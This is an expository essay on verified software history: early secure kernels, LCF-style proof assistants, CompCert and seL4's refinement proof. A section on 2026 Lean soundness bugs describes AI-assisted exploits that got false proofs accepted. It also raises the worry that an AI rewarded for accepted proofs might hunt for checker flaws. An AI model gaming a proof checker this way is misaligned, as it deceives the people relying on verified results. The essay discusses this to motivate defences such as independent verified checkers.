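# Verified software after the Orange Book: seL4, CompCert, DARPA HACMS and what they suggest for AI safety

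## Early attempts at verified operating systems, and what a software proof is

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or design meets a stated specification for every input the assumptions allow. Researchers first tried it on whole operating systems in the 1970s, largely with money from the US Department of Defense, which wanted to keep secrets of different classification levels on one shared computer. Most of those projects ended without a proof of the software that actually ran. From about 2005, other groups succeeded with smaller targets: CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C; seL4, the core of an operating system; parts of the software of a drone and a helicopter, in HACMS, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA; and later the cryptographic code inside web browsers. Some AI researchers would like similar safety proofs for AI systems.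 These projects are the nearest precedent for how long such proofs take and how much of a system they cover.

The early work concentrated on the kernel, the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. The reason, according to *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009), is that a fault in the kernel can undermine everything else on the machine, however carefully written.

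### How a proof differs from a test

In the 1970s some computer makers asked "tiger teams" to try to break into their products, and advertised it when a team found nothing. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a memoir of US computer security policy, says this meant little because a new team could generally break into the same system within a couple of weeks. Even after the maker had fixed every known flaw, the next team usually found another, often of a completely different kind.

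One line of C is enough to show the difficulty. Klein, in *Correct OS kernel?*, uses this one, in which all three variables are whole numbers:

`if (x < y) z = x/y; else z = y/x;`

Testing the program with x = 4 and y = 2, then with x = 8 and y = 16, runs both branches without error, so by the usual measure the tests cover all of the code. Yet the first branch divides by zero when x = −1 and y = 0, and the second does when x = 0 and y = −1. Klein grants that any human tester would think of zero here. In a larger program nobody can be sure of having thought of everything, and Klein's own list omits a case even for this small one. On a typical machine these numbers have 32 bits, and the smallest of them is −2,147,483,648. Dividing that by −1 gives a result one larger than the largest number that fits, and the C standard does not define what happens next. Testing every pair of inputs would catch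 this too, but there are 2⁶⁴ pairs, which would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second.

A proof that the division never fails starts from that claim and works backward to the conditions it requires. The divisor must not be 0, and it must not be −1 when the number being divided is the smallest possible. Knowing that x < y guarantees neither condition, so the proof attempt gets stuck at exactly the inputs that the tests missed. Suppose the programmer adds the assumption that x and y are always positive. The divisor is then positive whichever branch runs, so it is neither 0 nor −1, and the division cannot fail. This argument covers about 4.6 billion billion pairs of inputs, but it does not cover calls that pass in a zero.

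"The division never fails" is already a specification, meaning a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a system must do or must never do. It is a weak one, since a program that always set z to 7 would satisfy it. Functional correctness is a stronger property, which means that the implementation does only what a specification of its whole behaviour allows. Such a specification for Klein's line could require z to equal the smaller number divided by the larger, with any remainder dropped. The line meets that specification for positive inputs, but the answer is 0 whenever the two numbers differ and 1 when they are equal, which is useless to anyone who wanted a ratio. The difference between what somebody formally specified and what people wanted, or what the real world does, is the specification gap. A proof that code meets its specification does not reveal this gap, so people have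 to look for it by other means. Klein's team tested their kernel's specification against their own expectations, which Klein reports was a lot easier than testing the code.

### Refinement and the trusted base

A kernel has thousands of lines of code, so reasoning about security directly on each line is impractical. Verification projects usually describe the system at two or more levels of detail instead, and prove that each detailed description refines the more abstract one, meaning that the abstract description allows every behaviour of the detailed one. For example, an abstract description might require only that the kernel pick some waiting program to run next. Code that picks the program at the head of a queue of waiting programs refines that description.

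Refinement allows much of the remaining work to be done on the abstract description, where it is far easier. Klein and colleagues explain that any property written in Hoare logic and proved of the abstract description also holds for the code. Hoare logic is a notation for claims of the form "if this holds before the code runs, that holds afterwards". They add that not every security property has this form. Secrecy does not, and refinement can fail to preserve it. If the abstract description permits any choice of the next program to run, then code whose choice depends on another user's secret still refines it, and anyone watching the order in which programs run can learn something about the secret.

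Every chain of refinements stops somewhere, and whatever lies beyond the last refinement belongs to the trusted base. The trusted base is everything that is not proved but must be right for the proof to hold of the real system. For the one-line program, this includes the compiler, which has to translate the division correctly, and the processor, which has to carry it out. It always includes the specification. It also includes the proof checker, the small core of a proof assistant (a program for writing and checking proofs) that decides whether a proof is valid.

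### What the Orange Book required

The idea of a kernel small enough to verify came from a 1972 study that James P. Anderson's company wrote for the US Air Force. Its panel wanted one mechanism to check every access to data, and it had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass and small enough to analyze completely. The panel considered mathematical proofs of correctness but, according to Schaefer, judged them well beyond what people could do by hand and left computer-aided proof to future research.

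Eleven years later, in August 1983, the Department of Defense published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover. The Department reissued it as a formal standard in 1985. It sorted computer systems into seven classes, with A1, "verified design", at the top.

An A1 system needed only the protective features of the class below, but its maker had to give a stronger argument that they worked. The maker had to write a formal model of the security policy, in practice rules about who may read and write data of which secrecy level, and prove that the model was consistent with its axioms and sufficient to support the policy. The maker then had to write a formal top-level specification of the design and show that it agreed with the model, by formal proof where tools existed and by informal argument where they did not. An informal argument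 was enough to show that the code matched the design, backed by testing and a search for hidden channels that might leak information. The Orange Book discussed proofs about source code in a section on what might lie beyond A1, and said they had turned out to be difficult. The highest rating therefore certified a proof about the design, and an A1 system could still contain ordinary programming errors.

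### How far the early proofs reached

The most ambitious of the early projects was the Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS), which the research institute SRI began designing in 1973. Its designers specified seventeen layers, from hardware up to user commands, and finished the design in 1980. However, Neumann and Feiertag (2003) acknowledge in *PSOS Revisited* that the team carried out only some simple illustrative proofs and that it would be incorrect to call PSOS a proven system. Half a century after the project began, Heiser, in *It's time for truly secure operating systems*, still found no operating system that was provably secure as a whole.

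UCLA Secure Unix had a more modest goal, but its verification got further into the code. Its team set out to prove functional correctness by refinement, as the seL4 team later did. Klein and colleagues report that the team finished 90% of the specification and 20% of the proofs in five person-years of work. The simplifications that made verification feasible also made the kernel about ten times slower.

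KSOS, the Kernelized Secure Operating System, was meant for real use as a secure replacement for Unix on a common minicomputer. Ford Aerospace's *Secure Minicomputer Operating System (KSOS) Final Report* (1981) describes how a tool turned the specifications of all 34 kernel calls into about 1,600 logical formulas. If every formula was true, any system built to those specifications would keep the secrecy levels apart. An automatic prover failed to prove 315 of the formulas according to the report's text, or 138 according to its table. An unproved formula was not necessarily a security hole, since the prover was sometimes too weak to prove a true one. But the work exposed errors that the contractor, the subcontractor and the customer had missed in several rounds of inspection. One let a program learn from an error message whether a program at a higher secrecy level existed.

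The same project showed how a proof can go wrong. The engineers could help the prover by adding statements without proving them. Some of these statements were unwarranted, so the prover accepted formulas that it should have rejected. The engineers caught the problem but then ran out of money before they could check the final version of the specifications. Ford Aerospace completed only trivial demonstrations of code proofs, and estimated that proving code was at least ten times as hard as proving a design.

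Honeywell's SCOMP, a sister project to KSOS, was the first system evaluated against the A1 requirements. *Analysis of a Kernel Verification* (Benzel, 1984) called it the first commercially available formally verified operating system, which was fair by the usage of the day, when "verified" referred to the design. The official evaluation, *Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP). STOP Release 2.1* (Padilla and Benzel, 1985), gave SCOMP its A1 rating but expressly declined to guarantee that the system was free of implementation flaws. Digital Equipment Corporation also did formal work on the design of a security kernel for its VAX computers, aiming for an A1 rating, but cancelled the kernel in 1990 before it went on sale.

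The one early proof that reached all the way down was of a very small system. William Bevier's KIT was a kernel of 320 machine instructions, which shared one processor among a fixed number of programs and passed messages between them. It had no file system and no shared memory, and it could not start a new program. Bevier (1988), in *Kit*, proved a refinement theorem of this shape:

translate(run_machine(s, e′)) = run_abstract(translate(s), e)

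Here s is any valid state of the computer with KIT loaded, and e is any sequence of outside events, such as characters arriving from a keyboard. The theorem is that a matching sequence e′ exists for the real machine code, such that running the machine code from s with e′ and then translating the result into abstract terms gives the same state as translating s first and then running the abstract kernel with e. The machine takes many steps to do what the abstract kernel does in one, so the result holds only if device interrupts do not arrive too quickly, a condition implicit in the use of e′.

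The proof took 3,561 lemmas, about eleven for each instruction, and a computer checked all of them. It exposed a bug that would have been hard to find by testing. If a device interrupt arrived immediately after a program had asked the kernel for a service, the kernel ignored the request. Bevier called KIT the first mechanically checked proof that a complete kernel was correctly implemented. Bevier also acknowledged that the proof was about a mathematically defined computer, which was assumed to be buildable, and that proving a kernel correct for an existing processor remained to be done.

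Nobody took that step for a long while. Evaluation at class A1 faded during the 1990s, and an international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book. Even its top level, Klein notes, required formal proofs only of the design. Looking back on the 1980s, Klein compares the full verification of programs to controlled fusion power, with about thirty years of research still to go. For software that turned out to be roughly right:

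- 1973: SRI begins the design of PSOS.
- 1980: The PSOS design is complete, and the UCLA team publishes an account of its partly proved kernel.
- 1983: The Department of Defense publishes the Orange Book.
- 1985: SCOMP's evaluators publish its A1 rating.
- 1989: Bevier's proof of KIT appears in a journal.
- 1990: Digital cancels the VAX security kernel.
- 2006: Xavier Leroy publishes a machine-checked proof of the back end of CompCert.
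- 2009: Klein and colleagues publish the proof of seL4, covering 8,700 lines of C.
- 2012: DARPA starts HACMS, which runs until 2017.
- 2017: Mozilla ships verified cryptographic code in the Firefox browser.

Different kinds of evidence about the later projects help answer different questions. Anyone with the right software can recheck the proofs, which settles whether the code meets its specification. Attack tests, in which a red team (testers employed to attack a system) looks for weaknesses, give evidence about whether the specification and the assumptions were sound. Deployment records show who chose to use verified software. Cost and funding records show how much labour the proofs took and whether customers or governments paid for it. Expert opinion is weaker evidence, but it can be compared with opinion in the 1970s, when prominent computer scientists argued that proofs of real programs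 would never work.

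## How proof assistants became strong enough for large programs

The seL4 proof was about 200,000 lines long, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a compiler researcher. Nobody can check that many lines by reading them, so confidence in the proof depends on a proof assistant, which is itself a large program with bugs. Isabelle, which the seL4 team used, took up 133 megabytes by 2019, though much of that was proof libraries. The design that makes such a program trustworthy comes from LCF, a system from the 1970s.

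### How LCF protects its theorems

Robin Milner wrote the first version of LCF at Stanford in 1972. It was named after the Logic for Computable Functions, which Dana Scott had devised for reasoning about programs. A user stated a goal, split it into smaller goals with a fixed set of commands, and used a simplifier to prove the easy ones. According to Gordon's *From LCF to HOL*, memory limited the length of proofs because the program stored every step, and users could not easily add their own commands.

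Milner moved to Edinburgh around 1973 and built a successor that removed both limits. Edinburgh LCF carried out each step of a proof and then discarded it, keeping only the resulting theorem. Gordon compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the start of a proof to make room for the end. But without the steps, a theorem is just a formula labelled as proved, so the system has to prevent other code from putting that label on a formula that nobody has proved.

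Milner made "theorem" an abstract data type in ML, a programming language his group designed for the proof assistant. Other code can access an abstract data type only through a fixed set of functions, and the only functions that could create a theorem were the axioms and inference rules of the logic. ML checks types strictly, so it rejects any program that uses an ordinary formula as a theorem. The code for the rules is the proof checker, and it can stay small however large the rest of the system grows.

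A short derivation shows how this works. Write ∧ for "and", and p ⊢ q for the theorem that q holds whenever p does. Four rules are enough:

- assume(p) gives p ⊢ p.
- left(t) takes a theorem t that concludes p ∧ q and gives one that concludes p.
- right(t) takes the same kind of theorem and gives one that concludes q.
- both(s, t) takes a theorem concluding p and a theorem concluding q, and gives one that concludes p ∧ q and keeps the assumptions of both.

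Let A be "the divisor is not 0" and B be "the divisor is not −1", the two conditions that made the earlier division safe. Swapping them takes four steps:

1. assume(A ∧ B) gives A ∧ B ⊢ A ∧ B.
2. right, applied to line 1, gives A ∧ B ⊢ B.
3. left, applied to line 1, gives A ∧ B ⊢ A.
4. both, applied to lines 2 and 3, gives A ∧ B ⊢ B ∧ A.

Few people would want to write a long proof by working forward from axioms, so LCF users worked backward from the goal with tactics. A tactic is a function that takes a goal and returns simpler goals, along with a second function that turns proofs of those into a proof of the original. For example, given the goal p ∧ q, a tactic can return the goals p and q and a function that combines their proofs into a proof of p ∧ q.

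A faulty tactic can waste a user's time, but it cannot create a false theorem. Suppose that a programmer makes a mistake in the tactic, so that it returns p but omits q. A user asks it to prove A ∧ B from A alone. B does not follow from A, because a divisor that is not 0 can still be −1. The tactic returns the single goal A, which `assume(A)` proves. No goals remain, but the recipe still has to produce a theorem, and the only one it has is A ⊢ A. Calling `both` on two copies of it gives A ⊢ A ∧ A. Using `assume(B)` as well gives A, B ⊢ A ∧ B, which has the extra assumption B. Both results are true theorems, but neither is what the user asked for, and comparing them with the goal exposes the failure. If the recipe passes the bare formula B to a rule that expects a theorem, ML rejects the program.

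Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel acknowledge in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) that this makes proof tools harder to write. But it also lets users write tactics as complex as they like without adding to the code that everyone has to trust.

### From LCF to HOL, Isabelle, Coq and Lean

Scott's logic was too unusual for most purposes. Mike Gordon, who had worked on Edinburgh LCF, wanted to verify hardware, so he replaced Scott's logic with higher-order logic, in which statements can be about functions as well as individual objects. This suits hardware because the signal on a wire is a function from time to voltage. Gordon launched the resulting system, HOL, in 1986, and by 1991 more than 80 projects were using it. John Harrison and Konrad Slind later reworked its axioms and rules to produce HOL Light.

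Lawrence Paulson began Isabelle in 1986 as a framework that could support many logics. Isabelle/HOL, its version for higher-order logic, appeared in 1991 and was mainly the work of Tobias Nipkow, according to *50 years of proof assistants*. All these systems kept Milner's abstract type of theorems, but they differ in how much code implements it. Gordon notes that Isabelle's core is considerably more complex than HOL's because it includes a powerful procedure for matching formulas.

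Coq, which its developers renamed Rocq in 2025, also grew out of LCF but uses a different logic. Paulson and Gérard Huet improved LCF together in the early 1980s. Paulson (2022) recalls in *Memories* that Huet then used that code in early experiments with a logic called the calculus of constructions. Those experiments led to Coq, in which Leroy later proved CompCert correct. Leonardo de Moura's newer proof assistant, Lean, uses essentially the same logic as Coq.

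Coq and Lean store what Milner threw away. In their logic a statement is a type, in the same sense that "whole number" is a type in a programming language, and a proof is a value of that type. A proof that A ∧ B implies B ∧ A is a function that takes a proof of the first and returns a proof of the second. In Lean it can be as short as this:

`fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩`

Here h is a pair of proofs, one of A and one of B, and the function returns them in the opposite order. Tactics build such proof terms, and a small proof checker then computes the type of each finished term and compares it with the statement. The faulty tactic described earlier would produce a single proof where the type requires a pair, so the checker would reject the term.

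When a proof is stored as a term, someone else can write a second checker from scratch and run it on the same proof. Storing the term takes more memory, and the checker is more complicated because it has to implement many rules for data types and computation.

### What changed between 1980 and 2005

Edinburgh LCF, finished by 1978, thirty years before the seL4 proof, already had the architecture but lacked nearly all the features that make long proofs manageable. Gordon recalls that in the early 1980s, verifying a few registers and gates counted as significant. Researchers were verifying simple microprocessors by the late 1980s and pipelined hardware by the mid-1990s.

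Before anyone can prove anything about a C program, someone has to define C inside the logic, with programs as tree-shaped data and their meaning as a function or relation on those trees. LCF users introduced new types by asserting axioms about them, and one wrong axiom can make every statement provable, even false ones. The KSOS engineers had a similar problem with their unproved statements. Tom Melham wrote a package for HOL that builds tree-shaped data types from basic definitions and automatically proves the expected facts about them. Gordon thinks this tool probably did the most to turn HOL from a hardware verifier into a general proof assistant, and says it cut the work of describing a language in HOL from weeks or months to hours or days. Michael Norrish, who later joined the seL4 team, used HOL at Cambridge to define a large part of C.

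Users built libraries for these packages. HOL's users contributed theories of integers, real numbers, lists, sets and machine words, so later projects did not have to start by proving that addition is associative.

Automation mattered at least as much, because most steps in a program proof are routine. A simplifier rewrites expressions using proved equations, such as x + 0 = x, until no more apply. The better ones also use equations that hold only under a condition, after proving the condition. Gordon never got this feature working when he adapted Paulson's simplifier for HOL, and concedes that it would have saved users a lot of low-level work. Nipkow gave Isabelle a simplifier in 1989, and the *auto* command later combined it with a search through hundreds of logical rules. Automation also makes a proof of 100,000 lines easier to maintain. When the program changes slightly, a step that calls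 the simplifier will often still work, while a hand-written sequence of twenty rules probably will not.

Larger teams also needed to read one another's proofs. *Isabelle CADE 25 history* (2015) dates Isar, Makarius Wenzel's structured proof language for Isabelle, to 1999. An Isar proof states its intermediate claims, whereas a reader must replay a plain list of tactics on a computer to understand it.

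By the early 2000s, standalone automatic provers were far better at searching for proofs than anything inside Isabelle. Isabelle's developers connected them to Isabelle with Sledgehammer, a tool that matured just after 2005. Sledgehammer sends the current goal to the outside provers along with facts that look relevant. If a prover finds a proof, Sledgehammer keeps only the list of facts used, typically no more than eight, and has Isabelle's own tactics reprove the goal from them. An error in an outside prover therefore cannot produce a false theorem.

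Faster machines with more memory made all of this practical. The DEC-10 computer that ran Edinburgh LCF let a program address about 1.2 megabytes, and an ordinary desktop computer in 2005 had several hundred times as much memory. Software improved too, and Paulson and Huet's ML compiler alone made ML run about twenty times faster.

In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a Coq proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved the theorem in 1976, but their proof relied on computer calculations too long for anyone to check by hand. Gonthier proved that the programs for checking the many special cases were correct, then had Coq run them as part of the proof. His proof was about 60,000 lines, somewhat longer than the first 42,000 lines of CompCert, which was already under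 way by then. It shows that by 2005 a proof assistant could handle a long argument and a heavy calculation together.

### Soundness bugs before 2026

Milner's argument holds only if the rules are right. The first versions of HOL had rules for introducing definitions that seemed obviously correct, but Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones independently noticed that a definition could introduce a contradiction. Isabelle had a related problem with circular definitions. Its developers tightened the checks on definitions after one discovery in 2006, and again after other researchers found cases that the earlier checks had missed.

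PVS, a rival system without an LCF-style core, had a worse record on soundness. In 1998 its users Griffioen and Huisman, whom Paulson and colleagues quote, reported several recent proofs in PVS that true equals false. They kept using it, partly because they knew of only one case of somebody accidentally exploiting a soundness bug. A person trying to prove something true is unlikely to enter the strange input that triggers such a bug.

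That defence is weaker against a deliberate search for the strange input. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that people had found very few soundness bugs in Lean over many years, but that discoveries spiked briefly in 2026 as AI models became good at finding them.

### The false proofs of 2026

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a bogus Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, eventually leads to 1. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to how Lean's proof checker, called the kernel, handled data types defined in terms of other data types. The kernel builds an auxiliary type for these, and a parameter that the definition never used was missing from it. The kernel therefore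 never checked the expression given for that parameter, and putting nonsense there led to a proof of False, from which anything follows.

Kumar's proof also passed an old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Nanoda did not have this bug, but the old version had an unrelated one that let it accept the nonsense expression. Nanoda's author had fixed that bug about a week earlier. Lean's developers pushed a fix for Lean's bug within an hour of the bug report.

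More followed in August. The Lean (2026) release notes of August 10 list four other soundness fixes besides the Collatz one. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three further routes to a proof of False, which the Lean notes of August 21 describe:

| Fault in Lean | Effect on other checkers |
|---|---|
| The checker remembered past answers in a way that made its test for equal expressions depend on the order of earlier questions | Nanoda rejected both exploits that an OpenAI agent wrote |
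| The test for whether an expression is a statement answered "no" to malformed expressions when it should have rejected them | Nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, probably did not have the bug |
| A 32-bit counter could overflow and corrupt memory, on machines with at least 18 GB free | Checkers that did not run on Lean's runtime were unaffected |

The third fault, which the security company Trail of Bits found in September, was also outside the checker's logic. It was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory while Lean runs. The company's *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a few nonsensical lines as a checked proof of that theorem. The cause was an error in a function that extracts parts of a text. A correct checker is therefore not enough if the software running it can corrupt its memory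 or misreport its result.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, blames the Collatz bug on the decision to store proofs. Paulson argues that systems that store proofs seem to need everything inside the checker, and that large checkers have bugs. Paulson also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that the main one missed. The point about size is a good one, but the claim about independent checkers was out of date within a month, since nanoda rejected both exploits of the first fault in the table. Nanoda's record is mixed, but it is still useful because an attacker has to get the same proof past both checkers. Isabelle normally keeps no proof that a second program could check, and Paulson acknowledges that it has had soundness bugs too.

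This casts little doubt on the older proofs of seL4 and CompCert, which used other proof assistants. According to the Lean notes of September 14, all three of Selsam's bugs needed deliberately constructed input, which honest people writing ordinary proofs are unlikely to produce. The worry is that an AI system rewarded for every accepted proof might look for a flaw in the checker. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked to.

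### Verified checkers and what they assume

Lean's developers responded by adding checkers. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) announced on October 15 that Lean would include four besides the official one: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. A single command exports a proof and runs it through all of them inside a sandbox. Some of these checkers have a common origin, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a proof is correct. Lean4lean also had the Collatz bug, because the relevant part of its code was translated from the official checker.

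Con-leche is written in Lean and comes with a proof that it is consistent. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the program and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean. The consistency proof interprets everything that con-leche accepts in terms of sets. Each statement becomes a set, each proof becomes a member of that set, and False becomes the empty set. If every proof that con-leche accepts corresponds to a member of the right set, con-leche can never accept a proof of False, because the empty set has no members. A missing check like the one behind the Collatz bug would have made the consistency proof impossible to complete. Verification did not make con-leche slow. It checks Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematics library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using 31% fewer instructions than the official checker.

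The consistency proof assumes, among other things, that the set theory behind the interpretation is free of contradiction. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent formal system able to express basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Lean's logic is consistent exactly if standard set theory remains consistent when one adds infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual operations. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) credits this result to Werner and Carneiro. Mathematicians have studied inaccessible cardinals for most of a century without finding a contradiction, so this is probably the least worrying of the proof's assumptions.

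The official Lean checker is a bigger concern because it checked con-leche's proof. If it still had a bug, and the AI-written proof happened to depend on that bug, the proof would guarantee nothing. Running the same proof through the other checkers makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

The proof also doesn't cover the compiler and runtime used to run con-leche. To address this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and then proved that the translation refines the original checking algorithm, using Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean. Lean's compiler and runtime are unlikely to share a fault with Rust's, so a false proof would have trouble passing both programs. This approach adds Aeneas and the Rust compiler to the trusted base, which still includes the processor.

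When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, people used the checker con-leche to check it. But even a perfect checker cannot close the specification gap, as Paulson and colleagues had warned in 2019. The mathematics blog Xena's guide to such claims, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), advises running further tests whenever AI wrote the Lean code. OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers the month before, about 45% of them with Lean code, and nobody had yet run those tests on them systematically.

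## The proof of the seL4 microkernel

In July 2009 Klein's team at NICTA, a research centre funded by the Australian government, finished a proof in Isabelle/HOL that the C code of the seL4 kernel does only what its specification allows. Bevier had proved a complete kernel, KIT, correct about twenty years earlier, but it was tiny and written for a hypothetical processor. seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and it ran on ordinary ARM chips.

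seL4 is a microkernel, meaning a kernel reduced to a few functions, such as memory protection, scheduling and message passing. File systems, network software and nearly all device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. The kernel divides the processor's time among threads, each of which is one running sequence of instructions. A thread can act on an object, such as a page of memory or another thread, only if it holds a capability for that object. A capability is a token that identifies an object and the operations its holder may perform on it. Capabilities stay in memory that only the kernel can write, so programs cannot forge them.

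### Three descriptions of one kernel

Klein and colleagues described the kernel at three levels of detail:

- The abstract specification, 4,900 lines of Isabelle, defines the effect of every kernel call using sets, lists and functions. It leaves open how the kernel achieves that effect.
- The executable specification, 13,000 lines of Isabelle, fixes the algorithms and data structures.
- The C code is the version that runs.

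The executable specification began as a prototype in Haskell, a programming language in which programs resemble mathematical functions. Kernel developers could run real programs on the prototype, using simulated hardware, and revise the design while it was still easy to change. A tool then translated the prototype into Isabelle. An error in that tool could not invalidate the result, because the proof covers only the Isabelle text and the C code.

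Programmers rewrote the Haskell prototype in C by hand, because Haskell programs need a runtime much larger than seL4, and that runtime's automatic memory management is unsuitable for software that has to respond on time. The translation of C into Isabelle had to be correct, unlike the translation of Haskell, because a mistaken account of C would have produced a proof about a different program. The team therefore modelled memory the way the hardware presents it, as a function from addresses to bytes, and derived everything else about C's data from that.

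Two refinement proofs connect the three descriptions. The executable specification refines the abstract one, and the C code refines the executable specification. The C code therefore refines the abstract specification, which is the main theorem.

### Forward simulation, worked through on the scheduler

Refinement is a claim about whole runs of a system, and a kernel may run for years. Forward simulation reduces the claim to single steps. Let σ be a state of the abstract description and s a state of the more detailed one, and let R(σ, s) mean that σ is a correct summary of s. The team had to prove, for every σ, s and s′:

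if R(σ, s) and s → s′, then there is a σ′ such that σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′)

Each arrow is one complete step, such as a whole kernel call. If the two descriptions also start in matching states, the formula applies to each step in turn for as long as the system runs. R holds only if σ and s agree on everything that user programs can see, so no program can observe behaviour that the abstract description rules out.

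The scheduler, which chooses the thread to run next, is a good example because its three versions differ so much. The abstract version switches either to any runnable thread or to the idle thread, a placeholder for when there is no work. Suppose that threads T1 and T2 are ready to run, with priorities 200 and 100, while T3 has priority 250 but is waiting for a message. The abstract scheduler can switch to T1, T2 or the idle thread.

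The executable specification keeps a queue of threads for each priority and searches the queues from the highest priority down. T3 may still be in the queue for priority 250, because this version of seL4 did not always remove a thread when it began to wait. In that case, the search finds that T3 cannot run, removes it from the queue and moves on to T1. T1 can run, so the search must choose it.

To satisfy the formula, the proof has to supply an abstract step that also ends with T1 running. Such a step exists because T1 passed the test and so belongs to the set of runnable threads. Removing T3 from its queue needs no counterpart, because the abstract scheduler has no queues. The test is meaningful only if every entry in a queue is a thread, so the team had to prove that as an invariant, a property that holds before and after every step.

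In the C code, the queues are an array with one entry per priority, and each entry points into a chain of thread records linked by pointers. R now requires that following the pointers from entry 250 visits exactly the threads in the executable specification's queue for priority 250, in the same order. Removing T3 means overwriting pointers, so the proof must show that the new chain matches the shorter queue and that the writes corrupted nothing else in memory.

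The abstract scheduler is so permissive that a scheduler that always chose the idle thread would refine it. The main theorem alone therefore does not guarantee that an urgent thread runs first. The executable specification, which the C code also refines, provides that guarantee.

### What functional correctness covers

The proof allows for user programs that change any memory they have access to and make any kernel call, in any order, so it covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. If its assumptions hold, the kernel cannot crash, enter an infinite loop or make an invalid memory access, and no program can subvert it with malformed arguments.

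Invariants took up 80% of the effort in the first refinement proof. The team proved more than 150 of them, and the most complex concern deletion. Before a program can reuse a block of memory, the kernel must make sure that nothing still refers to the old objects in it. Searching the whole memory would be slow. The kernel instead looks at a tree that records which capability came from which, and checks only whether the capability for the block has any descendants. In simplified form, three invariants justify this shortcut:

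1. If an object contains references to other objects, a capability for it exists somewhere.
2. Every capability for an object inside the block descends from the block's own capability.
3. If object x refers to object y, then y contains a reference that leads back to x.

If the block's capability has no descendants, the second invariant implies that no capabilities exist for the objects inside the block. The first invariant then implies that those objects contain no references, and the third implies that nothing refers to them, so the program can safely reuse the memory.

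### Narrowing the kernel to make the proof possible

Such invariants fail briefly whenever the kernel updates its data. When a program changes a thread's priority from 100 to 200, the C code first moves the thread to its new queue and then records the new priority. In between, the thread is in the queue for priority 200 while its record still gives 100. If other kernel code could run then, the proof would have to cover what that code might do with the inconsistent data, and do the same for every other point in every kernel call.

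The team designed the kernel so that this could hardly ever happen. The verified version used a single processor core, so no second core could read the data halfway through an update. It also kept interrupts, the signals that devices send when they need service, switched off while kernel code ran. At a few points in long operations such as deletion, the kernel checked whether an interrupt was waiting. If one was, the kernel abandoned the call, handled the interrupt and restarted the call, repeating all its checks.

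seL4 moves memory allocation out of the kernel. User programs decide which kernel objects to create and which memory to use for them, and the kernel checks only that each new object fits inside free memory and overlaps nothing else. The proof covers this check but not whether the programs allocate memory well. Device drivers also run outside the kernel, except for a simple timer driver.

Most kernel calls have two phases. The first checks the arguments and permissions without changing anything, and the second makes the changes and cannot fail. The proof therefore never has to cover undoing a half-finished call.

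The programmers also accepted a restricted form of C. They could not take the address of a local variable, call a function through a pointer or use `goto`. The ban on taking addresses was the most inconvenient, because C programmers often use such addresses to return large results, but it allowed the proof to treat local variables as separate from the rest of memory.

Changes that made verification feasible had slowed the early UCLA kernel about tenfold. seL4 largely avoided such a slowdown. Its optimised code for sending a message, which the proof did not yet cover in 2009, took 224 processor cycles. OKL4, a related kernel that used hand-written assembly code, took 206. The verified version of seL4's code later took 227.

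Response time suffered more. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report that their first analysis gave a worst-case interrupt response time of about one second. After a redesign, which they had only partly verified by then, they could guarantee a response within 481 microseconds. Makers of commercial real-time systems typically claim a few microseconds, but they base this figure mostly on testing, and their systems usually lack memory protection.

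Narrowing the scope made the proof possible but moved some of the difficulty outside the kernel. A secure system built on seL4 still needs a correct memory manager, and often correct drivers, which the kernel proof does not supply. However, developers can verify those parts separately, relying on the kernel's proved properties.

### Defects that the proof exposed

The team kept count of the bugs it found at each stage:

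| Stage | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Student projects and a port to x86 processors, before the C proof began in earnest | 16 in the C code |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | About 250 in the two specifications |
| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 144 in the C code |

The bugs in the specifications included missing checks on user input and wrong assumptions about what would be true while the kernel ran. A refinement proof fails when two descriptions disagree. People then have to decide which one is wrong, and in seL4 it was sometimes the abstract specification.

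By the time the C proof started, the algorithms were sound, and most of the remaining bugs were typos, misreadings of the specification, or code that a programmer had forgotten to update. In one bug, the ARM interrupt controller returned 0xFF when no interrupt was waiting, but the C code compared the result with NULL, which is zero. Many of these simple errors could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

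The ratio of 144 to 16 exaggerates the advantage of proof over testing, since a few student projects and a port are not a thorough test campaign. The executable specification offers a better comparison because the team had tested it relatively well by running the Haskell prototype. Simple typing mistakes still made up a surprisingly large share of the bugs found there during the proof. Later verification also exposed errors in the optimised message path, which had looked finished in 2009 but handled a few rare situations wrongly. Fixing them raised the time per message from 224 cycles to 259, before further optimisation brought it down to 227.

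### Integrity and confidentiality

A kernel can match its specification and still be insecure if the specification permits something it should not. The team therefore went on to prove security properties of the abstract specification.

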